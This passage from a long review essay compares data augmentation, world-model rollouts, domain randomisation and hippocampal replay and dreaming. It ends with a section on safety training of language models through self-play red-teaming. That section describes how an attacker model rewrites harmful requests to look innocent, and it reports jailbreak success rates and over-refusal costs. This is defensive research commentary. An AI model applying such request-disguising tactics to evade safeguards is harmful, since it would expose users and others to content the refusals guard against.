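| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the simulation but did about as badly in the real game as random moves, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the simulation and beat the top public leaderboard score of 820.

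### Why noise helped up to a point

Most of the improvement came from restoring randomness that low temperatures had removed. Monsters in the real game fire at unpredictable moments. Suppose the model correctly gives a 5% chance of a fireball at each step. At $\tau=0.5$ this chance falls to 0.3%, and at $\tau=0.1$ it is practically zero. A controller that stands still for 100 steps would meet no fireball in 76% of simulated games at $\tau=0.5$, compared with 0.6% at $\tau=1$. In the experiment, the simulated monsters never fired at $\tau=0.1$, whatever the controller did.

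The unperturbed baseline is therefore $\tau=1$, not $\tau=0.1$. The real score rose by 899 steps between 0.1 and 1.15, but 675 of those steps came before the temperature reached 1. The other 224 came from adding noise beyond what the model had learned. That gain is about three times its standard error over the 100 games, but the table has only one result for each temperature, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of it.

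The same formula may explain why a little extra noise could help. Suppose the controller finds a corner of the room where the model predicts a 0.5% chance of a fireball and the true chance is 5%. Raising $\tau$ to 1.15 doubles the predicted chance to 1.0%, so hiding in the corner becomes less attractive. But it also distorts correct predictions, turning a correct 5% into 7.2%. At 1.30, the 0.5% becomes 1.7% and the correct 5% becomes 9.4%. The noise only partly corrects overconfident predictions, and it makes the simulation too dangerous everywhere else. If the simulation becomes too difficult, good and bad controllers die at similar times, so their scores do little to guide the search. At 1.30, the controller played more cautiously and its scores varied much less, but it survived for 339 fewer steps on average than at 1.15.

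An engineer also has to find the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber treat it as a setting to tune, so 1092 is the best of five results and probably a little high. The effect doesn't depend on a temperature of exactly 1.15, though. The notes accompanying the code, *world models experiments* (2018), use 1.25 and report a score of over 900 in the real game.

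Ha and Schmidhuber measured how well controllers trained in a flawed simulation transferred to the game it imitates. They tested the controllers only on the unmodified game, without faster fireballs, camera noise or adversarially altered frames. They also didn't train a controller in the real game, so the experiment can't show whether simulated experience is better or worse than the same amount of real experience.

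Shorter rollouts are an alternative to noise, because prediction errors have less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the agent's predicted and actual returns differed little, so there was no sign that it was seriously exploiting the model's errors. This is a single task with an accurate model, but it is a reason to compare noise with short rollouts as well as with an unperturbed simulation.

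### Randomising a hand-built simulator

Robotics engineers had a similar problem with hand-coded simulators. No simulator has exactly the right friction or lighting, and a policy that depends on the wrong values can fail on a real robot. *Domain randomisation* trains one policy on many versions of the simulator, in the hope that reality falls within their range. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which changes how things look, from dynamics randomisation, which changes physical properties such as mass, joint friction and contact forces.

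If $\xi$ is a list of simulator settings and $p$ is the distribution they come from, domain randomisation looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\;J_\xi(\pi)$$

This is the counterpart of data augmentation, with $\xi$ in place of the corruption. In Ha and Schmidhuber's method, temperature adds fresh noise at every step, but here the program usually draws the settings once per run, so a heavy robot stays heavy until the run ends. Unlike in their method, the engineer also has to know what may vary. For a humanoid robot, *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) changed the properties of the ground, the joints and the motor controllers at the start of each run, and pushed the robot at random every five seconds. It separately added noise to the robot's sensor readings.

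Too much domain randomisation can be harmful, just as too high a temperature can. *PIN-WM* (2025) warns that randomising over ranges much wider than those found in reality makes the task harder to learn and often leads to cautious policies that perform worse.

People write these simulators, so the experience isn't self-generated in the sense used here. The perturbations reflect outside knowledge about which properties of the world vary, and part of the benefit may come from that knowledge.

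### World models that work against the policy

A policy with a good average can still fail badly in some versions of the world. Several recent methods therefore change the learned model to make the policy do worse during training. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, solve

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\phi\in\Phi}\;J_\phi(\pi)$$

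where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the world model and $\Phi$ contains the models whose predictions stay close to those of the best fit to the recorded data. This has the same structure as adversarial training on images, but the perturbation changes the model's predictions instead of the pixels, and the limit applies to the distance between models.

As a side effect, the limit on $\Phi$ lets the model become much more pessimistic only where data is scarce, which is where exploitation is most likely. Elsewhere, the model can't change much without contradicting the data. An adversarial model can therefore counter exploitation more selectively than temperature, which adds noise everywhere.

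Chen and colleagues tested their policies on twelve simulated robot tasks and three tasks that involve controlling plasma in a fusion reactor. In the robot tasks, they added random noise to each change of state, with a standard deviation of 5% of the change. They found that this small amount of noise clearly hurt leading methods and report the best overall results for their own. Without noise, their method performed about as well as the leading methods and better than RAMBO, an earlier method that also trains against an adversarial model. The comparison with RAMBO shows an improvement in how the adversary works, but it doesn't measure the benefit of having one.

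*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses a diffusion model that generates a whole rollout at once. As the model removes noise from the rollout, the method pushes each step towards lower total reward. The policy trains on the difficult rollouts that result. The target is the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For example, if eight of ten runs earn 900 points and the other two earn 100 and 140, the average is 744, but the conditional value at risk for $\alpha=0.2$ is 120.

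Foffano and colleagues rely on the established result that this target equals the worst average an adversary can produce by making any rollout up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely. With $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can make the two bad runs five times as common, so the other eight never occur. The method therefore concentrates on low-reward rollouts that are possible under the model, rather than on arbitrary disasters. They report that their policies coped better with changed physical parameters than policies trained with leading robust methods. The most informative comparison would be with PolyGRAD, the method they built on, which also trains on rollouts from a diffusion model but doesn't push them towards low rewards.

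A policy trained to handle errors in its simulation can also handle changes in the real physics, because in both cases the real environment differs from the simulated one. For example, a real floor might have less grip than the simulated floor because the model was wrong from the start or because someone polished the floor later, but the policy has to cope with the same difference in grip.

### Tests under changed dynamics and sensor noise

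Ordinary training in a world model gives little protection when the rules change. *Tape* (2026) tested an agent modelled on DreamerV3, a widely used system that trains its policy on rollouts from a learned model. The test environments followed simple update rules, some of which were not used in training. The model's single-step error rose only slightly under new rules, from 0.12 to 0.15. But errors grew about fourfold over 16 steps, and the agent fully succeeded in about 3.6% of the tests. A planner given the true rules succeeded in 18.7%, so the task was hard even with a perfect model.

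In *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a DreamerV3 policy drove a simulated car to its destination under the original dynamics but went off the road when the researchers scaled two vehicle parameters to 0.75. A version with vehicle dynamics built into its model stayed on the road. This single demonstration, with one pattern of traffic, suggests that a better model can sometimes serve the same purpose as a perturbed one.

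Results for sensor noise look more encouraging at first. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) trained a vehicle to explore unfamiliar spaces using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The table shows how much performance each agent lost under three perturbations. SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms that learn without a world model.

| Perturbation | DREAMer-VXS | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.1 m in the lidar distances | 8% | 23% | 31% |
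| Noise in the vehicle's actions | 12% | 28% | 35% |
| 20% of the lidar beams blocked | 15% | 32% | 41% |

The agent with the world model lost less than half as much as the others in every test. But the three agents differ in much more than their training data. DREAMer-VXS has a recurrent memory, so it can fill in a blocked beam from what it measured a moment earlier. Its developers attribute the result to this memory and to the world model having learned to filter out noise. Neither reason involves perturbed rollouts. A fair test would train the same agent with and without added noise in its simulation, as Ha and Schmidhuber did at temperatures of 1.15 and 1, and then test both versions with a noisy lidar.

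### When a model learns from its own rollouts

All of these methods use simulated experience to change the policy, while the model learns from real data or at least has to stay close to it. In *Phasor Agents*, Trappe (2026) tried letting the model learn from its own rollouts as well. His agents are networks of coupled oscillators that navigate small mazes. During an offline phase named after REM sleep, the network reconstructs transitions between places from its weights, perturbs them and uses them to update its estimate of each place's value.

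This replay raised the success rate from 43.0% to 88.5% when the agent started in the part of the maze where it had trained. An equally long offline phase without learning made no difference. Scrambling the replayed patterns reduced success in the unfamiliar part from 54.1% to 8.8%, so the content of the replay must matter. The experiment didn't include unperturbed replay from the same network, so it can't show whether the perturbation helped. A version of Dyna that replayed exact records of past moves did better still, with success rates of almost 100% in the familiar part and 91.6% in the unfamiliar part.

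Trappe also tried using the replayed transitions the network was most confident about to strengthen its transition model. He writes that this "hurts performance" and left the option off. This is weak evidence because he gives no figures and describes the tests as early, but there is a good reason to expect the result. Suppose the model confidently predicts that a wall is a passage. Replaying a walk through the wall makes the model more confident in that prediction, and there is no real wall in the replay to correct it. Updating the values is safer because it only works out the consequences of the model's existing predictions, although the values will also be wrong if those predictions are.

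### Noise in the simulation and noise in the camera

The noise in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulation changes the predicted codes. The controller trains without any images, and the encoder that turns camera frames into codes stays fixed, so their method doesn't train the encoder to handle fog, blur or adversarial changes to a frame. The controller may tolerate small random errors in the code, but a corrupted frame can shift the code much further, or in a direction the noise rarely shifts it.

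*VIGOR* (2026) describes the same gap in DreamerV3. The policy trains on states the model predicts, but the deployed agent infers its state from the current image. An altered image therefore leads to a wrong state and a poor action. Each state also feeds into the next, so the error can last for many steps after the image returns to normal. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) argues that training to reconstruct images may make this worse, because it encourages the encoder to keep the details of a corruption along with everything else in the image.

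Few studies have tested world models against attacks on their inputs. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, notes that earlier research mostly measured reward, the amount of data needed and the quality of the codes. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four families of world model and found that the encoder was the key to robustness. Adversarial training of the encoder made all four significantly more robust. Noise in the simulation, by contrast, mainly protects an agent against errors in its own model, and to some extent against changes in how the world behaves.

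## How replay in the brain compares with engineered augmentation

When a rat rests, its brain does something like the rollouts of a world model. It runs through paths in places the rat has explored, including some the rat never took. Researchers can record this activity with electrodes. Most of what they know about dreams comes from people describing them after waking, and these reports support different conclusions than recordings do.

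### Place cells and replay

The hippocampus contains *place cells*, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs through a maze, its place cells fire in the order it passes their spots. Later, while the rat sits still or is in NREM sleep, many of these cells fire again in a similar order during *sharp-wave ripples*, short bursts of activity across the hippocampus. This replay can compress a run of several seconds into tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*. *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds* (Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) also describes slower replay, at the pace of actual movement.

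Robustness to corrupted images would probably depend on changes in the visual cortex, so replay there is especially relevant. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, review an experiment by Daoyun Ji and Matthew Wilson, who recorded from the visual cortex and hippocampus of rats and found that sequences of neural activity from a maze were replayed in both areas together. *Patterned activation of action potential patterns during offline states in the neocortex* notes that these joint events were more common than expected by chance but still relatively rare.

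Methods that look for replay by matching sleep activity to waking activity are biased toward faithful replay. The more the brain distorts an experience, the less the sleep activity resembles the waking pattern, and a heavily distorted replay would not be counted at all. So the recordings can show that some replay is fairly faithful, but not that most of what the sleeping visual cortex does is faithful.

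### Paths the rat never ran

*Hippocampal Replay is Not a Simple Function of Experience* (Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which rats ran through a maze with a left and a right loop that both led back to the start. In different blocks of trials, the rats ran only the left loop, ran only the right loop, or alternated between them. The rats sometimes replayed one loop after running the other for more than ten minutes, and they replayed a loop more often if they had rarely run it. Some replays joined part of one loop, played forwards, to part of the other, played backwards. IGERT, a US doctoral training programme that reported on the work, describes the resulting paths as shortcuts the rats had never experienced.

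Shortcuts like these can arise without a special mechanism or purpose. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* reproduced them in a simulated maze by picking stored experiences partly at random. The finding that the brain produces new sequences is therefore weak evidence that it evolved to do so.

Gupta and colleagues' rats were also awake and in the maze, so what they saw could have influenced the replay. *Hippocampal reactivation of random trajectories resembling Brownian diffusion* (Stella, Baracskay and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem. Four rats chased food pellets around a circular arena 1.2 metres wide and then rested in a separate box, where the researchers recorded the replay. They recorded between 100 and 383 likely place-coding neurons per rat, divided each ripple into windows of 15 spikes, and estimated which spot in the arena each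 window represented. About 2,000 ripples gave clear enough estimates to analyse.

They then measured how the distance between two replayed spots grew with the time $\Delta t$ between them:

$$\text{average distance}\propto(\Delta t)^{\alpha}$$

For movement in a straight line at constant speed, $\alpha=1$, so quadrupling the time quadruples the distance. For a Brownian random walk, like that of a dust grain in water, $\alpha=0.5$, so quadrupling the time only doubles the distance. The replayed paths had an exponent close to 0.5, whereas the rats' own paths did not fit a random walk. Replay also started from spots spread almost evenly over the arena, regardless of where the rats had spent their time.

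Decoding errors alone probably don't explain this. When Stella and colleagues shuffled the order of the spots within each ripple, the distance hardly grew with time. They also found little sign of organised paths through a new arena before the rats had explored it, so the random walks depend on a map learned from experience.

The order of the places varies in these recordings, but the places all belong to the arena's map. This makes replay closer to a rollout in a world model than to a photograph with grey squares over it. It could help a rat find a new route, but it's hard to see how it would help the rat recognise a familiar corner in fog. Federico Stella suggested in ISTA's *Memories of movement are replayed randomly during sleep* that such an abstraction of experience might serve planning or generalisation, but the recordings don't test either use.

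Human replay can also depart from experience in an orderly way. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019), in *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, taught people a rule for ordering objects and then showed them new objects in a scrambled order. During rest, their brain activity replayed the new objects in the order the rule implied. Adding random noise to the scrambled sequence would almost never produce that order.

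### What people report after waking

*The Overfitted Brain* (Hoel, 2020) collects the main figures on dream reports. People woken suddenly report dreams about 50–70% of the time, and in some studies over 80–90% of the time when woken from REM sleep. At most 1–2% of reports have anything to do with a specific memory, even when researchers count loose resemblances. People who play a lot of Tetris, even patients with amnesia, often dream of something like Tetris but not of the particular games they played.

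These dream reports and the rat recordings may not reflect the same process. Rats can't report their dreams, and the recordings above come from rest or NREM sleep, while the most elaborate dreams tend to come from REM sleep. A replay event also usually lasts only a fraction of a second. Some replay may contribute to dreams, but the hippocampus could replay real events often even if people rarely dream of them.

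Researchers also disagree about how strange dreams are. Hoel emphasises that they lack detail and break ordinary categories, as when one person turns into another. *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams* describes influential theories in which dreams are fairly realistic simulations of waking life. In Antti Revonsuo's threat simulation theory, for example, dreams rehearse dangerous events in a safe setting. This matters because Hoel's explanation depends on dreams being strange.

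### The overfitted brain hypothesis

An animal's days are much alike, so a brain that learns from them could overfit to its routine. Hoel proposes that dreams evolved to prevent this. In his account, random activity starts high in the cortical hierarchy and travels down the feedback connections, producing something like warped sensory input. Because this input is so unlike the day's experience, learning from it preserves the brain's ability to handle new situations.

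He links three features of dreams to methods from machine learning. Dreams are sparse, like the input to a network under *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. They are hallucinatory, like the simulations in domain randomisation, which vary beyond what is realistic. They also take the form of stories, which he explains by saying that people understand the world in terms of events, so random activity at the top of the hierarchy comes out as events.

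Hoel thinks this training has to happen offline, because an animal that warped its own senses while awake would have trouble surviving. Sleep may have first evolved for other reasons, such as clearing waste from the brain, and later provided a safe time for the training.

Before Hoel's paper, *Waking and dreaming consciousness* argued that the brain needs a wide range of dreams to avoid overfitting its internal model to a limited set of perceptions. In this account, dreaming helps by making the model simpler and better at prediction. Hoel objects that dreams should then become less surprising with age, whereas reports suggest that young children's dreams are dull and adults' are not.

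The largest gap in Hoel's account is the lack of a clear learning target. Data augmentation keeps the original label as the target, and perturbed dreaming in Deperrois and colleagues' model keeps the stored code. Hoel does not specify what the visual system should learn to perceive when a house becomes a spaceship in a dream. He criticises replay theories because there is no ground truth offline, so replay could introduce errors into memories. This objection applies even more strongly to his own theory, since the input is distorted on purpose. A stored code would solve the problem, but the brain would then need a reliable memory of the original.

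### The prediction about sleep loss

Hoel predicts that sleep loss, and dream loss in particular, harms generalisation more than memorisation. Let $M$ be a person's score on items from training and $G$ the score on new items of the same kind. The prediction is then

$$G_{\text{rested}}-G_{\text{deprived}}\;>\;M_{\text{rested}}-M_{\text{deprived}}$$

This is testable, but a positive result could easily mislead. Suppose rested people score 95% on trained items and 75% on new ones, and tired people score 90% and 60%. Accuracy falls 5 points on trained items and 15 on new ones, which looks like strong support for Hoel. But the odds of a correct answer fall from 19:1 to 9:1 on trained items and from 3:1 to 1.5:1 on new ones, roughly halving in both cases. If tiredness made every item harder to about the same degree, it could produce this result without overfitting. A good test would make the trained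 and new items equally difficult for rested people, perhaps by showing the trained ones more briefly.

Keeping people awake also removes all of sleep and not just dreams. Hoel suggests a more specific experiment, in which sleep-deprived people watch artificial dream-like videos. If this restored some of their ability to generalise and an ordinary video of the same length didn't, tiredness couldn't explain the difference. (The next section describes a test of his prediction on a language agent.)

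### Rival explanations of sleep and dreams

The leading rival explanation is that sleep strengthens memories of what actually happened. *Sleep smart* summarises supporting evidence from recordings, in which hippocampal replay follows the waking order and coordinates with the cortex. *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition* describes an experiment by Björn Rasch and colleagues in which people learned the positions of images while smelling an odour. Those who smelled the odour again during slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage of NREM sleep, remembered the positions better afterwards. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* reports that, in animals, disrupting hippocampal ripples can worsen performance on a task and prolonging them can improve it.

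Hoel's figures on dream content count against the view that dreams are replayed memories. They count much less against consolidation in NREM sleep, which could happen without any dream. Faithful replay might also improve generalisation, because a brain that replays many different mornings in the same kitchen can learn what they have in common without distorting any of them. Better generalisation after sleep would therefore not by itself favour Hoel's theory.

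According to Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli's *synaptic homeostasis hypothesis*, learning during the day strengthens synapses overall, which would eventually leave no room for further learning, so slow waves in deep sleep weaken them again. Hoel points out that uniform weakening does nothing to a network of ReLU units, because the relative strengths stay the same. Real neurons have thresholds, however, so weakening might leave weak connections with no effect while strong ones survive, which could remove noise picked up during the day. The evidence is mixed, since some studies find that synapses also grow stronger during sleep. Sleep replay consolidation (SRC), which lowers most weights, resembles this hypothesis more than it resembles Hoel's.

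David Eagleman and Don Vaughn proposed that dreams keep the visual cortex active at night so that neighbouring areas don't take over some of its neurons. The eyes send it little input then, while the other senses keep working. On this theory, almost any visual activity would do, even if the brain learned nothing from its content. Hoel considers the idea compatible with his own. He thinks Crick and Mitchison's reverse learning is unnecessary, because warped input could improve generalisation without erasing particular memories.

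Several of these theories could be true at once, partly because they concern different stages of sleep. General findings about sleep can therefore do little to confirm or refute Hoel's theory.

### Generalisation and degraded speech after sleep

*Consolidation during sleep of perceptual learning of spoken language* (Fenn, Nusbaum and Margoliash, 2003) reports the behavioural result closest to robustness. The researchers trained people to understand synthetic speech that is hard to follow at first, then tested them on new words, so memorising the training words wasn't enough. Recognition improved right after training, declined over a day awake, and recovered completely after sleep.

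The listeners did generalise under a degraded signal, but they had practised on the same synthetic voice. A comparable classifier would train on foggy photographs and then label new foggy ones. The result therefore doesn't show that sleep prepares people for a type of distortion they have never encountered. Ordinary consolidation explains it well, since sleep may have restored what listeners had already learned about how the voice pronounces each sound.

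Hoel's own evidence is mostly about other kinds of tasks, and some of it fits his theory less well than he suggests:

- After sleep, people remembered pairs of words slightly better and resisted interference from competing pairs much better. Hoel counts this as generalisation, but the correct answers were still the memorised words.
- Too much practice at telling visual textures apart made people worse at it, and sleep restored their performance. In overfitting, though, performance on the trained task stays high while performance on new material suffers. A decline on the practised task itself looks more like fatigue.
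- Infants who slept were better at abstracting from what they had heard or seen, and adults were better at reasoning and problems that require insight. These results support a link between sleep and generalisation, but not a specific role for distorted dreams.
- In adults, perceptual tasks gained little or nothing from sleep, while cognitive tasks gained a lot. Hoel's explanation is that adult perception already fits the world well.

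If that last result and his explanation are right, a benefit to perception may be hard to find in adults. It could be easier to find in newborns, since they spend about half of their 16 to 18 hours of daily sleep in an early form of REM sleep.

None of the studies Hoel cites for his theory tested whether people could recognise blurred, noisy or partly covered pictures. The closest is an experiment with inverting goggles, where dreaming about the task was associated with better reading through them. The goggles distort vision severely, but in only one way, and participants practised with them while awake.

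In a direct human counterpart of the tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, people would learn unfamiliar categories from clean pictures only. Half would sleep and half would stay awake for the same number of hours. Both groups would then label clean and corrupted versions of new pictures. Sleep would have improved robustness only if it helped more with the corrupted pictures than with equally difficult clean ones. Both groups would also need to be equally alert at the test, for example after a nap and a break, because tired people may look less carefully.

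### Brains and algorithms compared

The table applies the five questions from the first section to the brain and to three engineered methods.

| Question | Replay and dreaming in the brain | Data augmentation | Perturbed dreaming | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the input come from? | Memories and learned maps | Labelled photographs | Pictures generated from stored codes | Labelled photographs |
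| What perturbs it, and how strongly? | New orders and combinations; in dreams also missing detail; strength unknown | Crops, flips or noise at a strength the programmer sets | Grey squares over part of the picture | The worst change an attack finds within a fixed limit |
| What is the target? | Unknown, but not a supplied label | The original label | The stored code | The original label |
| Which learning rule? | Changes at synapses, mostly driven by local activity and chemical signals | Backpropagation | Backpropagation | Backpropagation |
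| Is it offline? | In sleep, and partly in quiet waking | No | Yes | No |

All four get more out of limited experience by varying it. A rat that has explored an arena once can replay hundreds of paths through it, and a program can crop one photograph in hundreds of ways.

The brain is more selective about what it repeats than most augmentation is. *Rewarded Outcomes Enhance Reactivation of Experience in the Hippocampus* (Singer and Frank, 2009) found that reward increases reactivation. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience* (Gomperts, Kloosterman and Wilson, 2015) found that many reward-responsive neurons in the midbrain were active in coordination with replay while rats were awake and resting. *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information* found that replay during waking rest favours items people have learned less well.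 Gupta and colleagues' rats likewise replayed the rarely used loop more often.

A preference for weak memories somewhat resembles adversarial training, since both concentrate practice where the learner does badly. But adversarial training computes the small change to an image that would cause an error, and nothing in these recordings suggests that the brain does this when it chooses which memory to rehearse. Even in threat simulation theory, the dreamed events threaten the dreamer's body and aren't designed to make the visual system mistake one object for another.

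Hoel suggests that the randomness of dreams might also protect against adversarial attacks, as he says random stimulation does in artificial networks. But in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, training on random noise gave little protection against attacks. The comparison is loose because dreams have structure that independent pixel noise lacks. Still, to protect against attacks, that structure would have to match, by chance, the directions an attacker uses.

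### Does replay have to happen offline?

Hoel's survival argument explains why an animal shouldn't hallucinate while crossing a road, but it doesn't show that learning from replay requires sleep. Rats replay paths during short pauses, and an experiment by Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues found that ripples in awake animals support spatial memory, as described in Neuroscience News' *Awake Mental Replay of Past Experiences Critical for Learning*. Waking replay and sleep may work together, though. In the human study of weakly learned items, waking replay was more strongly associated with later memory gains in people who slept between sessions than in those who stayed awake.

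*Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used light to switch activity on and off in one half of the cortex of awake mice. This relieved the need for sleep in that half, but an equal, steady reduction in firing did not. Switching activity on and off in both halves during sleep deprivation rescued memory consolidation. So it may be enough for individual circuits to pause while the rest of the animal stays awake.

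Zhang and colleagues built an artificial network on this principle. It learned handwritten digits two classes at a time and then had to recognise all ten, a test called *split-MNIST* that measures forgetting. The network could keep 1,000 old images. In the offline version, learning stopped after each pass through the current digits and the network trained on old images. In the waking version, each batch of 16 new images came with a batch of 16 old ones, under two special rules:

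1. *Isolation* allows replay to change only those hidden connections that the current images aren't using.
2. *Rotation* makes units that fired for one batch sit out the next, which frees more connections for replay.

The table gives the final accuracy on all ten digits and the accuracy on new images as they arrived, before the network trained on them.

| Replay schedule | All digits at the end | New images as they arrived |
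|---|---|---|
| Offline, after each pass | about 89% | 87.6% |
| Waking, without either rule | 85.4% | 95.9% |
| Waking, isolation only | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| Waking, rotation only | 91.5% | 97.8% |
| Waking, both rules | 91.6% | 97.7% |

Adding an offline phase to the waking version with both rules raised its final accuracy from 91.6% to 92.4%. The offline phase also added more replay, so even this 0.8-point gain may not come from the timing. Once the network could replay old images safely during waking, a separate offline phase helped little.

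The comparison between waking and offline replay is less clear-cut. The waking version processed about 2.2 times as many old images as the offline version. When the researchers cut this to roughly the offline amount, waking replay still reached about 91%, but it used many more, smaller updates. On a second held-out set of images, an offline network of the same size reached 91.5%, 0.3 points behind waking replay. Offline replay did much worse when the network went through the data once, with 76.9% against 91.8%, probably because a single offline phase for each pair of digits was too short. These results suggest that waking replay can match offline replay here, and that it has a clear advantage if the network must perform well while it learns.

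Without the two rules, waking replay did worse than offline replay on average, which somewhat supports the idea that replay can interfere with current processing. But not every method has this problem. DER++, which uses backpropagation and mixes old examples with new ones, beat the waking version by 1.5 points when tuned for the same schedule and five passes through the data. Waking replay was also slower, taking 8.8 minutes to train on one processor thread, compared with 1.4 minutes for the offline version.

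Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting, not robustness, and their network replayed real, labelled, undistorted images. Distorted replay might interfere more with current processing, because a half-covered car and a clear one can require opposite changes to the same connections, so an offline phase could help by more than 0.8 points. However, isolation might remove the conflict by keeping replay away from the connections in use. Repeating the experiment with covered images on both schedules, then testing on covered digits, would answer the question for this network.

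## Language models that learn from text they generate or distort

A language model can generate its own training text, much as the generators in earlier sections make pictures. Researchers have used this in three different ways: a model can train on trick prompts it wrote, form a memory from a distorted record of the day's events, or train repeatedly on its own output. In each case, the text helps only if the target stays correct, meaning that the model still learns the right answer, fact or distribution.

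### Training against prompts the model writes itself

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but models often comply when a request is reworded. These reworded requests, called *adversarial prompts*, are the counterpart of adversarial perturbations, but they have to keep the purpose of the request instead of staying within a size limit. Developers usually collect these prompts and train the model to refuse them, and then attackers find new ones.

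Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had the model look for the new ones itself. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats this loop:

1. Take a plain request from a dataset in which half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. Have the model, as attacker, rewrite the request. A harmful request should look innocent but keep its purpose, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
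3. Have the same model, as defender, answer the rewritten request without access to the attacker's reasoning.
4. Have a separate judge model decide whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Update the weights by reinforcement learning. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, plus a bonus if the rewritten request is still as harmful or harmless as the original.

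The harmless requests are there because a defender that met only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. No single prompt can give it a negative average either, because the attacker would switch to that prompt. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this result from the average answer to every answer the defender might give. Both proofs rely on the judge to define safety, and real training only approximates an equilibrium. A model that refused everything would also be safe in this sense, so the proofs don't guarantee that the model is useful.

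### How much self-play adds

Liu and colleagues' most informative comparison is with a defender trained on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. The first three rows show how often attacks from three standard test sets succeeded, so lower is better. The last row shows how often the model answered harmless requests that look suspicious.

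| Test | Before | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On WildJailbreak, about two thirds of the improvement came from simply training on attacks, and the remaining 13 points came from self-play, which lets the attacker adapt. On DAN, self-play added nothing. The comparison is reasonably fair on compute, because the two kinds of training took almost the same total time when the researchers timed them on another model.

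The training also made the model refuse a few more harmless requests. How many more depends on the starting model. When Liu and colleagues began with a Llama model whose safety training had been removed, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 99% to 24%, but the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests the model answered also fell, from 99% to 81%. Other methods can cause far more refusals. One earlier defence, LLM-LAT, prevented nearly all harmful answers from another Llama model, but the share of harmless requests that model answered on a different test dropped from 92.4% to 0.4%.

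For both trained versions in the table, training also included ordinary conversations with answers that the original model had written. Self-play without these conversations produced a more robust model, with 27.2% attack success on WildJailbreak, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on a test of everyday instructions fell from 37% to 21%. With the conversations, the win rate was 38%. Self-generated text therefore served both to improve robustness and to preserve skills that self-play alone damaged.

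Liu and colleagues also trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. This attacker used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. It also preserved the purpose of the original requests much less often than in self-play.

Changing a request's purpose can make the defender's training target wrong. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one, Self-RedTeam rewards the defender for answering, because its judge labels the rewritten request. MAGIC bases the reward for refusing on the original request, so the defender would lose reward for answering the now harmless question.

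### Unseen attacks and attackers that get stuck

MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender because Wen and colleagues think one set of weights can't serve two opposing goals well. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also trains two models together, and argues that their goals aren't exact opposites, so one side's gain shouldn't always be the other's loss.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) identify two ways this kind of training goes wrong. The attacker can get stuck on a few tactics, and the defender can forget how to handle attacks it once resisted. They address the first problem by rewarding attacks from neglected cells of a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. For the second, they use replay, which keeps successful attacks in an archive and mixes some of them with new ones in each batch.

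The archive records how often each attack succeeded ($s$) and failed ($f$), and estimates its chance of success as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack enters with one success, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. If the defender resists it once, the estimate drops to 1/2, and a second failure lowers it to 2/5. The program deletes attacks with estimates below 0.45 once they have more than two trials, so one lucky refusal isn't enough to remove a dangerous attack. The counts shrink by 10% each round because evidence about older versions of the defender gradually becomes irrelevant.

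The table shows the results Yu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B. The second row averages over five attack programs not used in training, and the third row counts an attack as successful if any of ten multi-turn conversations works.

| Test | Before | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks | 70% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Unseen attack programs | 55% | 38% | 30% | 25% |
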